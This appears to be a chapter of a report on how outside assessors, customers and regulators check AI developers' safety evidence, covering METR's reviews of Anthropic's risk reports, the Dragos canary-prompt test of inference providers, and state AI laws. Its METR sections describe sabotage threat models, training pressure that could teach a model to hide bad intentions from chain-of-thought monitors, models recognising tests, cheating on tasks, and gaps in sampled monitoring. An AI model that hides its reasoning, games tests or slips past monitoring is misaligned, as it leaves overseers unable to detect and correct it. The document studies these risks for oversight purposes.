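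The researchers classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Of the 211, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. They then searched for a public response from the company that was specific, proportionate and explicitly linked to the finding, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. They found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings (86 percent).

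The 14 percent of findings counted as having a response is better read as a minimum. A developer that fixed a flaw without announcing it, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, would count as not having responded. Some companies probably kept fixes quiet, because publishing a fix could help attackers find similar flaws.

Outsiders can't give a company credit for fixes they don't know about. A company could publish a list of outside findings, with the date and status of each and its reasons for rejecting any, and withhold only the details that would help an attacker.

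Governments responded visibly to 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action. An assessor with excellent access and complete independence may still have little effect if nobody is required to respond to its report. Casper and colleagues compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that formal rules on access, response, repair and follow-up could make companies' responses more consistent.

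### The context an assessment should disclose

Readers can't weigh an assessment without knowing the conditions under which it took place. In 2025, Leon Staufer and colleagues proposed that assessors publish this information in a standard form called an audit card. Their paper, *Audit Cards*, names six kinds of context. The questions and examples below show how they apply to the arrangements of 2026:

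| Feature | What readers need to know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor identity | Who did the work, with what expertise and what conflicts of interest? | METR discloses its staff's social ties to AI companies. |
| Evaluation scope | Which systems, risks and questions did the assessor cover? | Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, not its security. |
| Methodology | How did the assessor gather and interpret the evidence? | METR published an appendix on its methods for the Hugging Face investigation. |
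| Resource access | What could the assessor see and use, and for how long? | The Hugging Face investigators had six days and could not query the main model involved. |
| Process integrity | Could the company influence the work or the report? | Anthropic could veto METR's review of its August risk report but not the assessments under the October terms. |
| Review mechanisms | Who can check or challenge the conclusions? | In Gujarat, other technical staff repeated some of the measurements. |

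Staufer and colleagues found that most evaluation reports left out important context, including the auditors' backgrounds and conflicts of interest, and the level and type of access they had to the model. Much of this would fit on a single page and reveal no trade secrets. If a company won't let an assessor publish even the terms of access, readers have a reason to discount the assessor's conclusions.

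## Anthropic's risk reports, read against the unpublished evidence

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports five times, and each time it saw unpublished material. Its reviews let readers compare a developer's published case with some of the evidence behind it.

The first two reports covered sabotage, which Anthropic defines as autonomous actions by a misaligned model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic listed eight or nine ways this could happen, such as a model planting flaws in code or poisoning its successors' training data, and argued that each added little risk. Its broader reports of February and August 2026 also cover the danger of a model automating research, in AI or other fields.

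In the first three reviews, METR graded the main claims on three points: whether Anthropic had supplied enough information, whether its reasoning was sound, and whether METR agreed with the claim. METR can agree with a poorly argued claim because it knows things that aren't in the report.

| Review | Subject | METR on the conclusion | METR on the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Agreed that the risk was low | Rigorous enough overall, with three significant issues |
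| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible | Several supporting claims weak without more work |
| May 2026 | Automated research, in the February report | Agreed that the risk was very low | Inadequate to establish the conclusion |
| October 2026 | Misalignment, in the August report | Agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low | Far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment |
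| November 2026 | Automated research, in the August report | Agreed that the risk was low | Plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold |

### The 2025 pilot

Anthropic based its case for Opus 4 on the claims that the model was unreliable at complex tasks taking more than tens of minutes, could not reliably hide its reasoning while attempting them, and was unlikely to have stable, dangerous goals. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers received the unredacted report, a draft internal review by Anthropic's staff, and samples of data from the company's alignment tests.

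The reviewers also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that training had not penalised the model for expressing bad intentions in its chain of thought. Such penalties could teach a model to stop writing down bad intentions it still has, which would make them harder to detect by monitoring its reasoning. Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report, and the system card for another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, later described how the company had dealt with the problem.

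The public could not have caught this error, because Anthropic has not published its answers to the checklist. METR caught it by asking a follow-up question, but had few ways to check the other answers. It asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers, and had spoken to only one by the time it published. That employee's account did not differ substantially from the company's. METR also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power it had used for its newer models.

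An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The final version listed 3 and 9, largely because Anthropic had revised its report in response. METR still disagreed with the report mainly because it thought Opus 4 might pursue bad goals "instinctually", without any written reasoning for a monitor to read. METR considered this unlikely, partly because the model's abilities were so limited.

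### The March 2026 review of Opus 4.6

When METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could no longer rely as heavily on its model's limited capabilities to argue that it was safe. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6 but had two major objections.

The first objection was that the alignment tests used artificial scenarios that the model could probably recognise. METR also knew of misbehaviour that the tests had missed. Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 runs of METR's own tasks, compared with 5 for its predecessor, although METR used different methods to detect cheating in the two models. The second objection was that Anthropic offered very little evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees.

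METR wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Relying on that record was reasonable, but such evidence becomes available only after release. It also offers little reassurance about a model that a company uses only internally.

Anthropic had redacted five passages from the public report. METR read them and judged that publishing them would have done the company some harm without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk. Information that Anthropic had left out of the report altogether was often more useful. METR asked more than two dozen questions and learned, for example, that an automated scan for training tasks that might reward power-seeking had failed on 4 percent of the tasks. Anthropic had done a basic check of those tasks by hand, and they did not seem more worrying than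 the others.

Another answer concerned a test of whether the model could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic disclosed privately that the test had methodological problems and that the published score was probably too high. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability to hide what it was doing, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments. Unlike a redaction, an omission of this kind is not visible to readers.

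Anthropic revised the report on 3 March, and METR then withdrew two significant and six minor issues. One of the significant issues was that Anthropic had not specified in testable terms which abilities a model would need for sabotage. The objections about the alignment tests and the survey remained.

METR also recommended that Anthropic monitor close to 100 percent of its use of Claude Code, its coding agent, instead of 10 percent. At 10 percent, if the company picks sessions at random, a model that misbehaves in a single session has a 90 percent chance of escaping review. Monitoring can also fail in the sessions it covers. METR's *Updates* page lists a separate exercise, published two weeks after the review, in which a staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities that reading a risk report would not have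 revealed.

### The survey behind the February 2026 report

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating AI research, and that the risk from automated research in any field was therefore very low. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on the same 16-person survey. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its supporting software, could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months.

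Three employees initially answered that this was likely and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five, and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, found several faults in this evidence:

- The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. If all 16 people had put the chance at 40 percent, Anthropic could still have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold.
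- Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk. Any mistakes it corrected would therefore lower the count of worrying answers, and mistakes in the other direction would stay.
- The questionnaire announced that its purpose was to help rule the threshold "in or out", and one table asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see". Employees may have taken the hint.
- In METR's earlier experiments, people had judged AI's effect on their own work poorly.

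One of the five had never directly answered the question after the follow-up. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50 percent and one gave no direct answer. METR had repeated the claim that all five changed their minds in its March review, and learned otherwise only through later correspondence. An outside assessor who works from a company's summaries can therefore pass on the company's mistakes.

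METR also found a gap in the argument itself. A model that can't fully automate research might still speed up AI progress enough to create the dangers that Anthropic was worried about. For example, models could write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse the results while people only chose the direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this conclusion on its own tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the evidence in the original report.

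METR reserves the label "critical" for an issue that makes it significantly disagree with a report's main conclusion, and it found no critical issues in this report. But it explained that without the outside evidence, it would have asked for much more information and might have used the label. A reader who knew only that METR found no critical issues could easily think the report was sounder than it was.

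METR wrote a second version of the review that allowed for two corrections it expected from Anthropic. One would disclose the missing answer, and the other would state that the question specified "modest" improvements. With these corrections, the description of the survey would be accurate, but 16 answers to a poorly designed question would still not be good evidence.

### The August 2026 report

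Anthropic's next risk report was 186 pages long and described the situation as of 15 July 2026. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It kept the rating for automated research at "low" but was less confident in it, because its best tests had become too easy for its models.

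Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier that was part of its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. METR had not reviewed the weapons sections of the February report, so its agreement with other parts of the report provided no reassurance about those sections.

Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the August report but had not. METR reviewed two sections anyway. For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. They thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. That reason for low risk is temporary, since Anthropic is trying to make its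 models more capable.

The internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these made its monitoring seem weaker to the reviewers than the public evidence suggested. In March, by contrast, METR had found that the redacted passages made little difference. What a review finds about the redactions in one of a company's reports may therefore not hold for the next.

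METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. It saw the private version of Anthropic's report and extensive internal data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

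In the public version of the August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported the same position when the report came out. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

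Brinsa reports that METR used figures from the private version to calculate the acceleration implied by one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and got 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public and private statements don't contradict each other. The estimate, 1.97, was below 2, and Anthropic had a reason to think the true figure was lower still. But 1.97 is only 1.5 percent below 2, and nobody can measure the speed of research that precisely. The public wording showed that the estimate was below 2 but not how close it was. Some details behind the estimate may be commercially sensitive, but it is hard to see how a competitor could have used the admission that the factor might exceed 2.

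### How fast Anthropic's research is accelerating

METR published a separate assessment of the acceleration on the same day as its November review. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

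They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The main measurement they could publish was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The estimates varied widely:

| Basis of the estimate | Rate compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
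| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same data under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising |

The 95 percent interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. The estimate also depends on the assumed distribution of task difficulty in the benchmarks, and METR thought most of the alternative distributions fitted the data about equally well. The figure of 1.4 may reflect earlier Anthropic scores that were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or models that are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

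METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. It confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation. However, one researcher it interviewed thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI.

This doubling is a different measure from the factor of 2 in the August report, which compared research with and without AI. Suppose the old rate was 1 and the new rate is 2. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, the rate would have risen to only 1.2 without the extra help from AI, so that help made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2). The full effect of AI would be somewhat larger, because Anthropic was already using some AI in the earlier period. Someone could therefore accept METR's estimate for October and still think Anthropic's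 public statement about July was correct.

Employees' impressions of their own productivity are a poor guide to either measure. In informal Slack polls, they estimated on average that Anthropic's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for a training run, and the experiment may fail.

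METR's access had limits too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's description of the access as unprecedented, but Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not request or receive permission to use the unreleased models itself. If Anthropic had recorded a benchmark score incorrectly, the error could have carried over into METR's estimate.

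### What the redactions cost readers

The evidence that Anthropic redacted from the assessment includes an analysis of bottlenecks. According to Mowshowitz, METR found none that would prevent further acceleration, which is among the most important findings in the assessment. A shortage of computing power, for instance, might slow research even if AI could write all the code, and outside experts can't judge from the public version how METR dealt with such possibilities.

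METR cautions that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its own team was not unanimous about the doubling. Readers therefore cannot decide whether they would have interpreted the evidence the same way, and METR acknowledges that they must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

A reader of only the public version can still conclude that Anthropic's benchmark scores have probably been rising faster since late 2025, and that most members of a well-informed outside team believe the company's progress has roughly doubled. METR's use of unreleased models strengthens the first conclusion. Scores from public models alone could plausibly be explained by a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but the newer internal models made a lasting change look more likely.

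Readers of the public version can't check why METR settled on about 2 when other analyses gave 1.1 or 1.4, whether AI caused most of the acceleration, or whether Anthropic has now passed the relevant threshold in its own policy. Cotra, quoted by Mowshowitz, concludes from the assessment and the policy that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration". In its formal review, METR judged it only plausible that the July models had crossed the early warning threshold, but the assessment Cotra read covered the period up to late October.

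Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. His agreement gives the findings some support because he has seen the missing evidence. But admitting that its research is speeding up may not hurt Anthropic, since investors may welcome faster progress. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR published the assessment, as Chan and Huamani (2026) noted in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

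### Parliament's request for the full report

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, gave Anthropic a week to supply the complete assessment or explain each redaction, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026).

Anthropic refused on 4 December. Pip White, its head of UK and Ireland, wrote in a letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. She said that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, and she called the findings serious. She accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. She gave one general reason for all the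 redactions and did not address them individually.

Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in a letter with the same title, and asked for a confidential copy. He argued that reasons for not publishing information do not justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee. Anthropic's reply had not distinguished between the two, and the company had already shown the material to METR in confidence. Each extra reader does increase the risk of a leak, and members of Parliament might need expert help to interpret training data. The UK's AI Security Institute, which already works with Anthropic on the safety of its models, could perhaps provide that help. Byrne also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. He set a new deadline of 11 December.

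## How customers check a supplier's evidence

A business customer can often read documents that a supplier won't publish, because it can refuse to buy without them. Suppose an insurance company wants an AI service to summarise claims letters, many of which contain medical details. The supplier built the service but doesn't run the model, so it passes each letter to a hosting company that does. The supplier promises on its website that the service is secure, that nobody stores the letters, and that the model behaves responsibly.

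Before signing, the insurer would typically receive an audit report under a confidentiality agreement, one or two certificates, a link to the model's system card, and a draft contract.

### What each document covers

The audit report is usually a SOC 2 report. Promise Legal's *SOC 2 Compliance Roadmap for Startups (2025)* describes SOC 2 as a security audit standard for service organisations, which run software or store data for other businesses. An accounting firm examines the supplier's controls, such as a nightly job that deletes processed letters, against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Every SOC 2 report covers security, but the supplier chooses whether to add any of four other subjects, including confidentiality and privacy. An insurer that cares about deletion should check whether the report covers those two.

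A Type I report gives the auditor's opinion on whether the controls were well designed on one date. If a nightly deletion job was well designed but crashed the next day, the report would still be correct. A Type II report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, usually between three months and a year. The auditor tests only a sample, so some uncertainty remains. If the auditor picks 25 nights at random and the job ran properly on all of them, it could still have failed on up to 11 percent of all nights, at 95 percent confidence.

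ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI. A certificate means an outside body found that the supplier had a suitable management system, with policies, named responsibilities, risk assessments and a routine for correcting problems. The supplier decides how much risk to accept, so two certified companies may tolerate very different rates of harmful answers.

AIUC-1 is a newer certification for AI agents, systems that can take actions such as issuing a refund. The AICPA and AIUC, the company behind the standard, now offer it together with a SOC 2 examination. Desai calls the combination promising because it adds technical tests of the agents and repeats them every quarter. But a supplier that changed its model the day after a test could run the new model for almost three months before the next test.

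| Document | Who produces it | What it covers | Evidence about the model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type I | Accounting firm | Design of controls on one date | None |
| SOC 2 Type II | Accounting firm | Operation of controls over a period | None |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Certification body | The system for managing AI | None directly |
| AIUC-1 certificate | Outside assessor | An agent's safeguards, with quarterly tests | Yes, for the agent tested |
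| System card | Model developer | The developer's tests of the model | Yes, but usually self-published and not about the supplier's product |
| Contract | Supplier and buyer | What the supplier owes the buyer | None, unless it sets a measurable standard |

None of these documents is likely to show how often the service invents a diagnosis when it summarises a letter. The insurer could find out by running 300 old letters through the service and having staff check the summaries. If they found no invented diagnoses, the rate for similar letters would probably be below 1 percent.

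### Reading the small print

A buyer can ask a supplier the same questions that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, recommends to auditors of model developers. Its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)*, published in June 2026, tells auditors to obtain any SOC 2 Type II, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 reports and confirm that these cover the systems used to train and run the models. It also tells them to check that audits happen at least once a year and include major changes, and that an independent auditor has confirmed that earlier faults were fixed.

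The insurer should first compare the product it is buying with the description of the audited system. The auditor may have examined only the supplier's older document-storage product, not the summariser. SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates rarely identify a model version, so the insurer should ask the supplier to name the version in the contract. Cryptographic proof of which model produced an answer is not yet practical for most commercial services.

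Customers can easily overlook subcontractors, because SOC 2 rules let an auditor "carve out" a subcontractor, naming the company in the report but leaving out its controls. If the auditor carved out the hosting company, the report would provide no evidence about the controls where the model processes the letters. The insurer would need the host's own report and a list of any other companies that handle the text. A SOC 2 report also lists controls that customers must operate themselves, which might include switching on the option not to store data.

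The dates of an audit report matter because it covers only a past period. If that period ended on 30 June and the insurer signs in December, no auditor has covered the five months in between. Suppliers often fill such a gap with a "bridge letter", in which they state that nothing important has changed. The letter is self-published evidence, even though the supplier sends it with the audit report.

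A Type II report lists each test and any exceptions, which are cases where a control failed. An auditor can give a favourable opinion despite a few exceptions, so the buyer has to read the list. For example, the auditor might have found that 2 of 25 former employees still had working passwords a month after leaving. The insurer should ask whether those people could have read customers' letters and whether the supplier has fixed the problem. An ISO certificate does not include this detail, but the buyer can ask for the audit report behind it.

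The buyer should also find out who did the work. Desai wants assessors to disclose relevant business relationships before they start. A supplier chooses and pays its own SOC 2 auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did under the system that produced so many false readings. RISCPoint's *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment* (2026) warns that the market is repeating the mistakes that destroyed the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002, after the Enron scandal. RISCPoint has a commercial interest in the subject, and it doesn't show how many reports are unreliable.

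A certificate can be a poor guide to security even if the assessor was honest. In September 2013, the American retailer Target was certified under the payment-card industry's security standard. About two months later, thieves began copying card details from its tills and took roughly 40 million card numbers. They had got into Target's network with a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor.

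### What the contract adds

The promise on the supplier's website may not bind the supplier, because many business contracts contain a clause under which the written agreement replaces everything either side said before. The insurer should therefore put the promise in the contract, in words precise enough for a court to apply.

A supplier that promises "We do not store your data" might still keep a copy for 30 days to detect abuse, or keep web addresses from the letters in a security log, and argue that neither counts as storing data. A better clause would list what the supplier must delete and when, state any exceptions, and require the supplier to impose the same terms on every company that receives the letters. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) points out that a no-storage setting binds only the company that receives the request, although the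 text may pass through several others.

If the contract limits the supplier's liability to a year's fees of $60,000 and a leak costs the insurer $2 million, the insurer will bear most of the loss even if it wins in court. Regulators may penalise the supplier for false claims, but a fine does not compensate the customer. The insurer may benefit more from contract terms that require the supplier to report leaks quickly and allow the insurer to inspect the relevant records and leave without penalty.

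All of these rights depend on somebody noticing that the supplier has broken its promise.

### The Dragos test

In 2026 the security company Dragos found a way to detect some broken promises from outside the supplier. Between July and November it sent nearly two million prompts containing fake secrets to widely used AI services. Its chief research officer, HD Moore, reported the results in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026), published on 19 November.

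The test worked as follows:

1. Dragos created login keys for Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The keys worked, but they belonged to empty accounts that recorded every attempt to use them. It also created unique web links.
2. It put different secrets in each prompt and recorded which model, route and privacy setting it had used.
3. It sent the prompts and waited for someone to try a key or open a link.
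4. When that happened, it looked up the secret to identify the prompt that had leaked.

Security specialists call a planted secret of this kind a canary. According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*, Dragos also traced the path of its requests. Some prompts contained a link to an image on Dragos's server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its address. Others contained deliberate errors, which led each company along the route to add its own error message to the one it received. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes this way, and several hundred included a system it could not identify. A supplier's list of subcontractors may therefore be incomplete, perhaps without the supplier knowing.

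*Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) describes how attackers stole data from at least three hosting providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The earliest theft was in mid-July. In the largest, attackers took every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October, including a couple of hundred AWS keys. They tested some of the keys within hours and tried to add their own users to the accounts. The providers were handling real customers' requests at the same time, and Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

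At the other two providers, the stolen requests included some marked for zero data retention, a promise not to store prompts and responses after processing. An attacker can copy a prompt as it arrives, so these thefts don't prove that the providers broke that promise. In the largest theft, some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers that the attacker was copying requests as they entered the provider's system. If so, deleting the requests after processing would not have protected them.

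Requests also leaked without a break-in. On an online marketplace for AI processing, sellers offered models at the lowest price, then recorded and read customers' requests. One person in France took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in to Dragos's test servers with them. Dragos also found that a routing company was sending some customers' requests to this marketplace without disclosing it. The company told Dragos it had stopped.

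### MiniMax's explanation

Dragos also reported that a Chinese AI laboratory had opened links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, and from about two-thirds of those marked "no data collection" or zero data retention. The same happened with requests sent through American hosting companies that resell the laboratory's models. Dragos did not name the laboratory at first. According to Le Monde Informatique's *MiniMax visé par des soupçons d'exposition de données* (2026), Reuters reported on 26 November that Dragos's investigation concerned MiniMax.

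MiniMax had published its own explanation two days earlier. It said its security monitoring system had extracted web addresses from some forwarded requests, including requests marked for zero data retention, stored them in security logs and automatically opened some of them. MiniMax said it had deleted the stored addresses and switched the mechanism off on the routes it had confirmed. Apart from the opening of the links, it found no sign in the requests it checked that anyone outside had received prompts or responses.

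This explanation fits much of the evidence. 송 (2026), in *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다*, reports that the test links were opened 40 to 130 hours after Dragos sent them, which could happen if a scanner worked through a stored list. But in giving this explanation, MiniMax also admitted that it kept part of some requests that customers had asked it not to keep. A web address can be confidential, because some private documents open for anyone who has the link.

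Two other observations are harder to explain. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one prompt, somebody posted the secret link it contained in a chat on Feishu, a workplace app owned by ByteDance. Within two minutes, three computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so the person who posted it must have got the full link from another source. KBY Technologies infers that someone had stored the whole prompt, but a security log containing only the link could also have been the source.

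The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), which summarises the Reuters report, adds that the links stopped being opened on 22 October. Researchers then saw attempts to download private code repositories named in prompts to MiniMax, which an automatic link scanner would not obviously do. MiniMax did not comment on the downloads or the Feishu chat.

### OpenRouter's response

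Many of the affected requests could have come through OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' prompts to a large pool of hosting providers. On 22 November, OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers, notified all potentially affected customers and withdrawn zero-data-retention eligibility from 125 endpoints. An endpoint is one provider's service for one model. OpenRouter said the findings showed no breach of its own systems.

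OpenRouter removed some endpoints as a precaution, so the figure of 125 is not a count of broken promises. By 1 December it had not named the three providers it removed, and neither it nor Dragos had said whether they were the three that attackers had breached. OpenRouter's notice links to statements from three hosting companies, including one from Together about leaked prompts in June and July. These statements support Dragos's general finding, but they do not show that any of the three companies was among those removed.

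OpenRouter will now require assurances and validation before it restores the label to any of these endpoints. It is adapting Dragos's method to run regular tests, and is also checking whether providers forward requests to third parties. Customers who relied on the label before November could not be sure what happened to their prompts, even though they had chosen the right setting.

### Why silence does not prove deletion

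A stranger can't guess a working AWS key. If Dragos put a key in only one prompt and somebody later tries it, the key must have come from that prompt or from Dragos's own records. A leak at Dragos would probably have exposed keys sent to many providers, rather than every key sent to one provider during a few short periods. The used key is therefore strong evidence that the prompt was exposed, although it may not show which company along the route was responsible.

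An opened link is weaker evidence of theft, since the provider's own software may have opened it. If the link is opened after a second, that could be part of normal processing, but if it is opened days later, someone must have kept a copy.

If nobody uses the planted keys, the provider may have deleted the prompts or stored them where nobody has looked. Or a thief may have ignored the keys or recognised them as bait. Suppose a buyer plants 300 keys, thieves copy a share *c* of the prompts, and they try each copied key with probability *u*. If the cases are independent, the buyer will detect the theft with probability 1 − (1 − *cu*)³⁰⁰.

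| What happens to the prompts | Chance that 300 keys reveal it |
|---|---|
| Thieves copy all of them and try half of the keys | Almost 100% |
| Thieves copy 1% and try half of those keys | 78% |
| Thieves copy 1% and try one key in 20 | 14% |
| The provider secretly stores all of them, but nobody tries a key | 0% |

In the last case the provider breaks its promise on every request, and sending more keys would not help. A buyer who sent all 300 prompts on one afternoon could easily have missed the short periods of theft in late October, and one who stopped watching after two weeks would have missed the Feishu chat. An auditor would have to examine the provider's storage, backups and logs, including the security logs, to establish that the data had been deleted.

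The insurer could still plant its own canaries with little effort and treat any use of one as an incident. If it uses OpenRouter, it can restrict each request to endpoints with zero data retention. Turning off training in the account settings is not enough, because that still allows providers that store customers' data but don't train on it. Dragos recommends choosing the hosting companies directly, checking that privacy settings change the route, and avoiding reseller marketplaces.

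Customers can also send less data. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, told users of three of those models to treat any secret they had sent as exposed. The insurer can't replace a claimant's medical history the way a software company can replace a leaked password. The insurer could remove names before sending the letters, or run an open model on its own computers. The cheapest complete machine on Dragos's list costs $6,950. Dragos thinks that, for most teams, self-hosting makes sense only for their most sensitive work, which could well include these letters.

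## What regulators require and what they can check

A customer who doubts an AI company's evidence can refuse to buy, but a government can make the company publish information, punish it for false statements, and inspect its records or test its models. Each of these powers is weak without the others. A company that must publish its test results but faces no penalty for lying could invent them. If it can be fined for lying but never has to open its records, its main risk is that employees will reveal the lie. Inspectors also need a clear claim to check the records against.

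### Duties to publish

California passed the first of three similar state laws in September 2025, and it took effect the following January. Its official name is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, but most people call it SB 53. The main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), such a developer must:

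- publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, and follow it;
- publish a report with each new model, summarising its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally;
- report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days.

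A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The framework must cover ten topics, such as the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous and the protection of unreleased weights. The company decides what to say about each. For example, it must describe its approach to using outside assessors, but the law does not require it to use any.

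SB 53 makes voluntary frameworks legally binding, because a large developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty. But the developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore wouldn't prevent a company from weakening a promise, as several did with their pledges to pause.

A developer can use a system card as its report on a new model. The leading developers already published system cards, and the law requires only summaries of the risk assessments, not the full test methods that many system cards leave out. Companies may redact trade secrets and material that could endanger security or public safety. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

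The incident rule has a large gap because, in most cases, an incident counts only if somebody dies or is injured, or if the harm is catastrophic. An analysis by the California State Assembly records that late amendments narrowed some categories to events that actually cause harm. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not cover the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, calls this a mistake.

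Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final text of New York's version, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules, so New York may be able to specify what a useful report contains. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident.

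Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. Its law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duty to publish a framework begins a year later. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three laws together amount to a national standard, because developers release the same models in every state. But a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress would override state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

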